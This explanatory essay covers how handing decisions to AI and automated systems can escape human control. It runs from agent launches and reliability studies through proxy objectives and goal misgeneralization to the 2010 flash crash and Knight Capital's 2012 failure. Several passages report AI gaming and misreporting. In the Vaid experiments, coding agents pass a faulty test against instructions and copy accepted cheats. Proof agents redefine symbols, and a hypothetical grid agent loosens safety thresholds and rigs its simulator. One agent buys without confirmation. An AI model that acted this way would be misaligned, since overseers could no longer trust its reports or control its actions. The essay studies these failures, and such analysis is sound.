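*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (AI Impacts, 2024) extends the argument to society as a whole. In its scenario, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand them most of the decisions where competence matters. The systems also manipulate situations to gain control of decisions that nobody meant to give them. People then lose control of the future, which turns out badly by human standards. "Better" can mean cheaper or faster as well as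 wiser, so people could hand over many decisions without superintelligence. They might still use a system that decides slightly worse than a person if it did so at a hundredth of the cost. Manipulating people into giving up further decisions would take much more ability. Whether humanity would lose its influence permanently also depends on more than the choices of individual firms.

The main counterargument AI Impacts gives is that people already own software far superior to them and don't generally lose power by using it. A driver who follows a route planner still chooses the destination. This argument is strong when users can judge the result, as the driver can on arrival, but weaker when they can't. AI Impacts quotes Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Interviews and trial periods may not reveal who is loyal,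 since a disloyal applicant can behave well until hired. Most people who use software today are more like the driver, but someone who lets an AI manage a pension may not find out for decades whether it did a good job.

### What happened when agents went on sale

Meta announced a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026 in *Introducing Muse*. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced Dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. Each dot works from its own cloud computer, where it can browse the web, and users can link it to over 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a dot can send emails and make purchases if the user gives it access to the right accounts.

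Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on the *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse within a month and a half. About a quarter of them used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200.

Zuckerberg's remarks illustrate both incentives. A newer model, Muse Wonder, had led people to use Muse more and keep using it for longer, which gives Meta a reason to build an even better model. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee on transactions that Muse helps with, so it stands to earn more as people let Muse handle more of their spending. In the first week, people bought so much that Meta had to work with the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. The episode shows how quickly a company can raise a limit that gets in the way of sales, though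 these limits were not safety checks.

OpenAI unveiled Dots, its always-on agents, less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra, so the company gave an existing model more authority while holding back a more capable one.

The two launches support Branwen's claim that people want systems that act, but OpenAI still leaves some decisions to users. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users decide what a dot may do by itself, and a separate check runs before it acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects that a television the user bought has become $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user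 approves. The user has handed over the monitoring and research but kept the final decision. How much control this gives users depends on how carefully they read each request, even after many in one day, and sales figures don't measure that.

OpenAI also released Dots in stages. Forlini reports that they began on a $100-a-month plan and reached the $20 plan in December, after OpenAI had worked with early users to make them more reliable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the release started small because Dots need a lot of computing power and because a small release would help everyone learn how people use them. Since caution and the demand for computing power both favoured a slow start, it is hard to tell how much caution alone would have slowed the release. Dots are now on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise.

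### Better on average, but not much more reliable

If people hand decisions to whatever decides better, which decisions they hand over depends on what they mean by "better". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

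Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Accuracy can rise without improving consistency, which is one of the measures of reliability. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that went from succeeding in one attempt out of five to four out of five on every task would be four times as accurate, but its consistency would stay at 0.36.

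Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. But recent models estimated their own chances of success more accurately than earlier ones and broke fewer rules. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which matters if agents are going to do people's shopping.

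The study shows that a large gain in accuracy need not bring a similar gain in reliability. It can't be used to judge how reliable Dots are, because its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the one that Dots launched with, and its two sets of tasks are a small sample of what agents do.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without supervision. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant if somebody checks its work. Programmers could adopt AI coding assistants widely despite their faults because they reviewed the code. If nobody checks, and the failures are independent, the agent has only a 12% chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure. Agents can also skip a required approval, as OpenAI's Operator did in 2025 when it made a purchase without the user's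 confirmation.

A company that looks only at an agent's average accuracy may therefore hand over a decision too early, when asking about its worst failures might have led the company to wait.

### Where people hold back

Buyers can impose a penalty themselves by refusing unreliable products. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. A customer who leaves after a bad mistake makes carelessness more expensive, as p does in the two-firm game. But customers can do this only if they notice the mistake and have another product to switch to. Concern doesn't always stop people from buying either, as Muse's 10 million users suggest.

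Regulators can spare companies the choice between safety and staying in business by holding them all to the same rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and it requires critical flight software to behave the same way every time. An aircraft maker can't undercut its rivals by skipping these checks, because it wouldn't be allowed to sell the aircraft.

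A company can also grant authority to AI in stages. AI Impacts' first example is driving, which it suggests people may soon rarely do themselves. The robotaxi company Waymo first tested its cars with safety drivers behind the wheel, then removed the drivers in limited areas and expanded city by city. It could therefore find problems while few of its cars were on the road. Staging makes the handover safer but doesn't prevent it, because the cars still end up without human drivers.

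It is rarer for a developer to make a model less capable on purpose. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, but kept the model's general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want an open release to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a mistake would be hard to undo.

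*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, and the model is still far better at hacking than the one before it. The cuts probably cost Moonshot little in sales, since K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Moonshot was also under political pressure, as the White House had accused it of using banned chips and China had just proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. Competitors did not have to make similar cuts, and an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% in Moonshot's own comparison.

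## How can a system with a narrow task work against people's interests?

Handing decisions to software would do little harm if the software reliably did what people want. But software can work against people's interests without pursuing money or power, as the supermarket's software did when it ordered too much fish.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) attributes a goal to something whenever that is a useful way to describe what it does. A driver who sees someone walking straight towards a crossing assumes that the person wants to cross, which is quicker than working out where each leg movement will lead. The same shortcut is often useful for a robot, though rarely for a rock. A machine can have a goal in this sense without being aware of anything, and there is no set level of complexity at which machines begin to have goals.

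A system's goal, in this sense, can differ from what people want for at least three reasons. Its designers may have chosen a proxy objective that leaves out something they care about. It may have learned a different goal from the one they intended, even though their feedback was correct. Or it may do exactly what its owner wants in a way that harms other people.

### A target that leaves something out

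*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who wants more of several features of the world but gives a robot a target that includes only some of them. The robot keeps improving its score on that target for as long as it can.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the features draw on shared, limited resources, so once those are fully used, more of one feature means less of another. The second is that some features are missing from the target, because nobody can list everything that matters. The robot takes resources from the missing features only because it can always raise its score that way. If the process reaches a stable state, each missing feature ends up at its lowest possible level.

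Suppose a trading firm's software divides 100 units of resources between profit, p, and market liquidity, q. Liquidity is how easily people can buy and sell without moving the price. The true value of the result is √p + √q, so each extra unit of either adds less value than the last. The software maximises only p.

| Profit p | Liquidity q | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
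| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the software helps, because profit is scarce and liquidity is plentiful. Beyond p = 50 it does harm, and each unit it moves to profit does more harm than the one before. Moving the first 30 units adds 0.7 to the true value, while moving the last unit alone subtracts almost 1. Over the whole process, the software's own score rises fivefold. A firm that ran a trial from p = 20 to p = 50 would correctly conclude that the software was making things better, and would have no warning of the later harm.

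*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the training of current AI models. Early in training, a higher score usually means better work. According to the paper, strong optimisation then pushes a model towards unusual outputs that the scoring system has rarely encountered, and the score stops tracking their quality.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. If every extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted feature can fall far enough, then pursuing any incomplete target to the end makes the designer worse off by any given amount. In the trading example, the loss is limited because liquidity stops at zero and the value stops at 10. The harm depends on how low the omitted feature can go, which is a reason to worry more about an army that measures success by counting strikes than about a shop that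 orders too much fish.

The assumption about shared resources can also fail, since a better algorithm might raise profit and liquidity together, at least for a while. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines a different problem, measurement error. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) The paper treats a score as the true goal plus an error. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, pursuing higher scores keeps improving the goal. With a variance of 4 for the goal, 1 for the error and no correlation between them, about four fifths of a very high score comes from the true goal.

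Pursuing an imperfect target goes wrong when huge errors are much more common than huge successes. An exam with small marking mistakes still picks out good students, but if a few candidates have bought the answers, the top marks mostly go to them. In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi work out, large errors also tend to accompany poor results, and performance on the real goal then falls towards its minimum as the score rises. So an imperfect target isn't always harmful, and you can't tell whether it is just from knowing that it's imperfect.

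*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that the gap between a score and the quality it stands for comes from using the score as a proxy, whatever the system intends, and that the gap widens as the system optimises harder.

### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes the experiment that produced the makeshift radio Krakovna mentions. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate steadily at 25 kilohertz without capacitors, the usual timing component. A genetic algorithm varied the connections between ten transistors and scored each circuit on real hardware.

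Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so early trials produced nothing for the scoring to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. With this change, ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. These were the makeshift radios, amplifiers that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, although the process had been given no information about radio waves. They scored well because each test took only 20 samples over two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time.

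Even the real oscillators had hidden dependencies. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to rely on the oscilloscope that was measuring them. Unlike the radio, which exploited a gap in the scoring, the oscillators did what Layzell wanted, but only under the conditions in that laboratory. A longer test would probably have exposed the radio, but it would have revealed the dependence on the soldering iron only if someone had happened to unplug it.

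### The right feedback and the wrong lesson

A system can also go wrong when its target is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game, rewarding it only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles and enemies skilfully. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, and the agent had learned the easier goal.

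In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys were plentiful instead, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were worthless.

Designers can build the same confusion of means with ends into a target. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal brings a large reward, M, followed by a long wait before the next chance. If the target also gives a reward of M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage, and a full cycle takes more than 20 steps, the agent gets more reward on average by staying at that stage forever and never reaching the goal.

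Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain why an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks down. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do this by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected repeated penalties. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Doing nothing would usually have scored about zero, so the agent did worse with its skills intact. To count this as goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour fits the goal of following its partner and that it could have learned to pursue the intended goal. They don't require an inner "desire" to follow.

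The equivalent in finance might be a trading program trained on years in which a central bank stepped in after every crash. It could learn to buy whenever prices fall, rather than when shares are cheap, and it would make real profits. The firm would not discover the difference until the first crash without a rescue.

### When the owner gets what they want

Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it takes account of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds software that recommends posts to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, he gave the software too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the software is serving him well at society's expense. The code and its effects are the same in both cases, so inspecting the software wouldn't show which one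 it was.

We can read the trading example this way too, because the firm keeps the profit while liquidity benefits everyone who trades. The firm may fully understand the table and still want p = 100. Similarly, pricing software that learned to keep prices high alongside its rivals' software would benefit every seller by making every buyer pay more.

Korinek and Balwit call a system socially misaligned only when it makes choices that society generally agrees are wrong. Harm to others is not enough, because most societies accept some harms, such as a company taking customers from its competitors by improving its product. This definition leaves many disputed cases open, but it does distinguish between remedies. Better engineering can help an owner who is unhappy with the result, but an owner who is happy with it has no reason to change anything until a law, a social norm or the market provides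 one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the examples so far, each system went wrong by itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on what happens when AI agents can see one another's work. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents were general language models whose narrow job was to write code to solve a programming problem.

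One of the tests for each problem contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade any attempt to get round the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent "cheated" if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example with code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

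When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label acts as permission and that the record shows agents how to cheat. The second explanation fits the rejected cheats better, because they still showed code that passed the test.

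Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others never did. Among the rest, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while those without one cheated 2% of the time. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

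Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted an earlier cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the earlier cheat had no label. Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in another experiment, after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

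These effects may not be the same size in ordinary work, because about 80% of the agents used a single model, GPT-5.6-luna, and every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Models may rank differently in other studies. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied far more often than GPT-5.5 in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). That study also found that cheating could pass between agents through code, shared memory and written plans, even from small models to stronger ones.

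Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can come up with one themselves. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the theorem trivially true. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, and agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

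A company that tests an agent alone might therefore measure a cheating rate of 7%, then put the agent in a team where the rate is many times higher, even though the model and the rule against cheating are the same. This applies to general models doing narrow jobs. A fixed pricing formula can't learn to cheat by reading another program's work, though its interactions with other programs can cause problems in simpler ways.

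### Are narrow systems easy to test and correct?

Because a narrow system has few situations to deal with, its makers can often test it thoroughly and fix the problems they find. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their coin-collecting agent by placing the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most known cases of this kind of failure have been benign, and that designers can usually patch a target once they have seen what is wrong with it. They also prove, in their model, that a flawed target can still be useful if the system pursuing it is limited enough. For example, the trading firm could get most of the benefit by preventing its software from raising p above 60, where the true value is still 14.1.

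The 2% fix worked because the researchers already knew that the coin's position mattered. Marklund and colleagues argue that a complex setting has too many possible failures to list in advance. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most of these outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing its tests. Their agent is superintelligent, but a less capable agent could also loosen the thresholds if it had permission to change them. Blocking the agent's access to the simulator would at least stop it from rigging the tests this way.

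A system can also change the conditions it was tested in. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so a test at that stage would not have revealed a problem. Then it became good enough to clear almost the whole forest, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing. In a version where a cleared forest never grew back, the agent cut down every tree.

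Testing programs separately can miss failures that arise when they interact, even if each program is trivial. In 2011, two Amazon sellers offered the same out-of-print book about flies. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one seller's software set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other's set its price at 127% of the first. Either rule gives a sensible price if the rival's price is fixed, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27, in each round. Starting from $100, the price would take about 52 rounds to reach $23.7 million, its level when one of the sellers noticed. Nobody had to buy the book, and the sellers could correct the price in moments, but two programs trading with real money would have been spending it throughout the rise.

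The system's speed also affects whether people can correct it, as it did for the supermarket's manager. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete target can keep producing improvements if someone regularly replaces it with the features that matter most at the time, provided the system doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. Suppose the trading software starts at p = 20 and moves five units a day from liquidity to profit. A manager who reviews it once a week first sees it at p = 55, just past the best point, and can tell it to restore liquidity. If it moves five units an hour, it reaches p = 100 in 16 hours, days before the first review.

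## What happens when automated trading goes wrong faster than people can react?

The trading software in that example takes 16 hours to do its worst damage, but real trading software can take minutes. Two American cases are especially well documented. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital traded billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake in 45 minutes. The programs at the centre of both cases followed fixed rules and weren't AI in the modern sense, so the cases help us judge how badly people can lose control of software that doesn't learn or plan.

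### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. Their staffs published a reconstruction of it that September, titled *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, recalled that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as a kind of insurance, because the sale makes money if the market falls. By 2:30 pm in New York, the value of outstanding orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

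At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Each minute, its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute. The algorithm ignored the price and how quickly the sale was going, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The company had made one other sale this large in the previous year, using human traders and algorithms that did consider price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

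Some of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use software to trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

By 2:41, the high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and over the next few minutes they sold about 2,000. The E-mini fell 3% in four minutes. The high-frequency traders also traded heavily with one another, which raised the volume, so the fund company's algorithm sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Over roughly the same period, the price fell another 1.7% and the outstanding buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

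At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, but the algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares were still in trouble. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved strangely, so that staff could check the data. Each pause protected the firm but removed a possible buyer from the market. Some sell orders could then be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder offers as low as one cent that dealers had posted to satisfy a rule and never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash'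 probe* describes. By about 3:00, most prices had returned to sensible levels.

The five-second pause applied to both buyers and sellers, whereas the firms' own pauses mostly removed potential buyers. A safeguard that is sensible for one firm can make things worse if many firms use it at once.

### How selling can feed on itself

Suppose that each 1% fall in the price triggers sales that push it down by a further k%. Those sales trigger others, so an initial fall of 1% becomes

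1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)%, as long as k is below 1.

The table shows how far the price has fallen after a given number of rounds, counting the initial fall as the first.

| Feedback k | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | no limit |

At k = 1, every fall causes another of the same size, and the formula no longer gives an answer. Only something outside the model can then stop the selling, such as new buyers, sellers running out of things to sell, or somebody closing the market. When k is above 1, each fall is bigger than the last.

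Small changes in k matter much more when k is already high. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the total fall from 2% to 2.2%, but going from 0.9 to 0.95 raises it from 10% to 20%. A market can therefore absorb falls for years and then drop sharply after an ordinary one because a few buyers have left. The speed of each round doesn't change the total fall, but it determines whether anyone can step in. People have most of a month before the 20th round if each round takes a day, but only about 20 seconds if each takes a second.

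A trading pause helps if it lowers k, the ratio of each round's price fall to the previous round's. Suppose k is 0.9, the first fall is 1%, and the exchange stops trading after five rounds, when the price is down 4.1%. If buyers return during the pause and k drops to 0.5, the total fall is about 4.8%. If k stays at 0.9, the price still ends up 10% lower after trading resumes.

The fund company's rule added another feedback loop because it based the algorithm's sales on trading volume. Suppose other traders would exchange 20,000 contracts a minute anyway. If nobody resells the contracts the algorithm sells, its sales settle at about 2,000 a minute. If fast traders resell each one five times, its sales settle at about 3,900 a minute, because the resales also count as volume. With just over ten resales per contract, its sales would keep growing until it had nothing left to sell. The company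 had limited its share of the trading, but much of that trading came from firms that didn't want to keep the contracts they bought.

### Who caused it?

The joint report treats the large sale as the start of the fall, but not everyone agreed. CME Group, which owns the exchange, replied that the sale made up less than 9% of E-mini volume while it was under way, and that more than half of it took place while prices were rising. The timing agrees with the regulators' figures, since the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. But a sale can start a fall without making up most of the trading. The market data company Nanex argued that the algorithm mostly waited for buyers to accept its offers, and blamed high-frequency traders instead.

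In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun examined records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classed 16 of roughly 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these accounts did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. They concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash, although an early version of the paper adds that their response to the selling made it worse. Because the software was trading as it did on quiet days, a firm that tested it for unusual behaviour could have found nothing wrong.

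Another suspect emerged in 2015, when US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with "spoofing". A spoofer places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept, in this case to make others believe that many people want to sell. Prosecutors said Sarao's orders made up at least a fifth of all orders to sell E-minis on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. However, he had switched off his spoofing program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, so it is hard to treat him as the whole explanation.

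Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit", and that still seems the best reading. In the model's terms, thin demand, fake orders and fast reselling may all have raised k, and the large sale was enough to set off the rest.

It is also unclear how much of this was new. *Electronification of trading*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), considers whether electronic markets might simply make volatility easier to see. When markets ran by telephone, dealers who didn't want to trade could leave the phone unanswered, and Timothy Massad, then chairman of the CFTC, joked that they "likely took long coffee breaks". Being unable to reach a dealer is as bad for an investor as being offered a terrible price, except that it prevents the investor from selling for a cent. Electronic markets lack these built-in pauses, so someone has to add them.

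### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The trouble in the flash crash came from many programs reacting to one another, whereas Knight's failure began inside one company. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces that failure back almost a decade.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, had relied on a counter to stop it when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely.

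In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. It was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Nobody else checked the work, because Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

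At 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not set them up as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders properly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg. That server received 212 small customer orders and sent out millions, which led to over four million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%.

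Senior staff noticed almost at once that a huge position was building up in one account, but the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not show the limits Knight had set, and fell behind when volume was high. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

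By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it mostly didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted positions accumulated. Those positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes, so a limit that automatically blocked new orders could have stopped the trading almost immediately. Knight's limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. People had to notice that Knight had passed it and then work out what to do, the same arrangement that left the supermarket's manager a day behind the ordering software.

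Drexler's hope that small failures will teach developers to avoid large ones also looks weaker after what happened at Knight. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system to prevent a repeat but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Do pauses and limits work?

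The United States had market-wide circuit breakers, rules that stop all share trading after a large fall, well before the 2010 flash crash. The crash didn't trigger them because the Dow fell by about 9% at its lowest point and the first threshold was 10%. Regulators soon added pauses for individual shares, banned stub quotes and clarified which trades exchanges could cancel. In 2013, a system called "limit up-limit down" began to block trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the limit is usually 5%. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Regulators also changed the market-wide thresholds to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. The first two usually stop trading for 15 minutes, and the third ends it for the day.

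The 7% circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that it had worked as intended, though the exchanges were partly judging their own mechanism. Prices did not always recover after a halt. On 16 March, the S&P 500 closed 12% down. Investors had good reasons to sell that day, and a pause can only reduce the part of a fall that comes from sales triggering more sales.

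Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single one. Arbitrageurs usually keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they could not do so safely when trading in the fund or some of those shares kept stopping. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

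China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close that a pause gave investors reason to sell before the market closed. In the model, a pause that frightens people raises k. On 7 January, the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading, and the authorities suspended the breaker after four days of use.

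Controls that check orders before they reach the market have a mixed record too. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block mistaken orders and orders that exceed set financial limits, and the rule was in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance and technology staff had reviewed its controls and decided that the controls met the rule, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

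In May 2022, safeguards at Citigroup in London partly contained a trader's mistake. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the other $189 billion through to a selling algorithm. Because the algorithm was set to spread its sales over the day, the trader had time to cancel the order when the algorithm had sold only $1.4 billion. Those sales were enough to cause a brief fall in European share prices, which a limit that rejected the whole order would have prevented.

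### What people could take back

For the stock market as a whole, both failures were short. Exchanges could still stop trading and cancel transactions, and other firms could keep trading once the faulty orders had stopped. But after the flash crash, exchanges cancelled only trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, so someone who sold a $40 share for $20 did not get it back.

Knight got much less help. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks and let the rest stand. Knight regained control of its software in 45 minutes, and the market returned to normal the same morning, but the firm could not recover the money it had lost. Within days it needed $400 million from outside investors, and it permanently lost its independence the following July, when it merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

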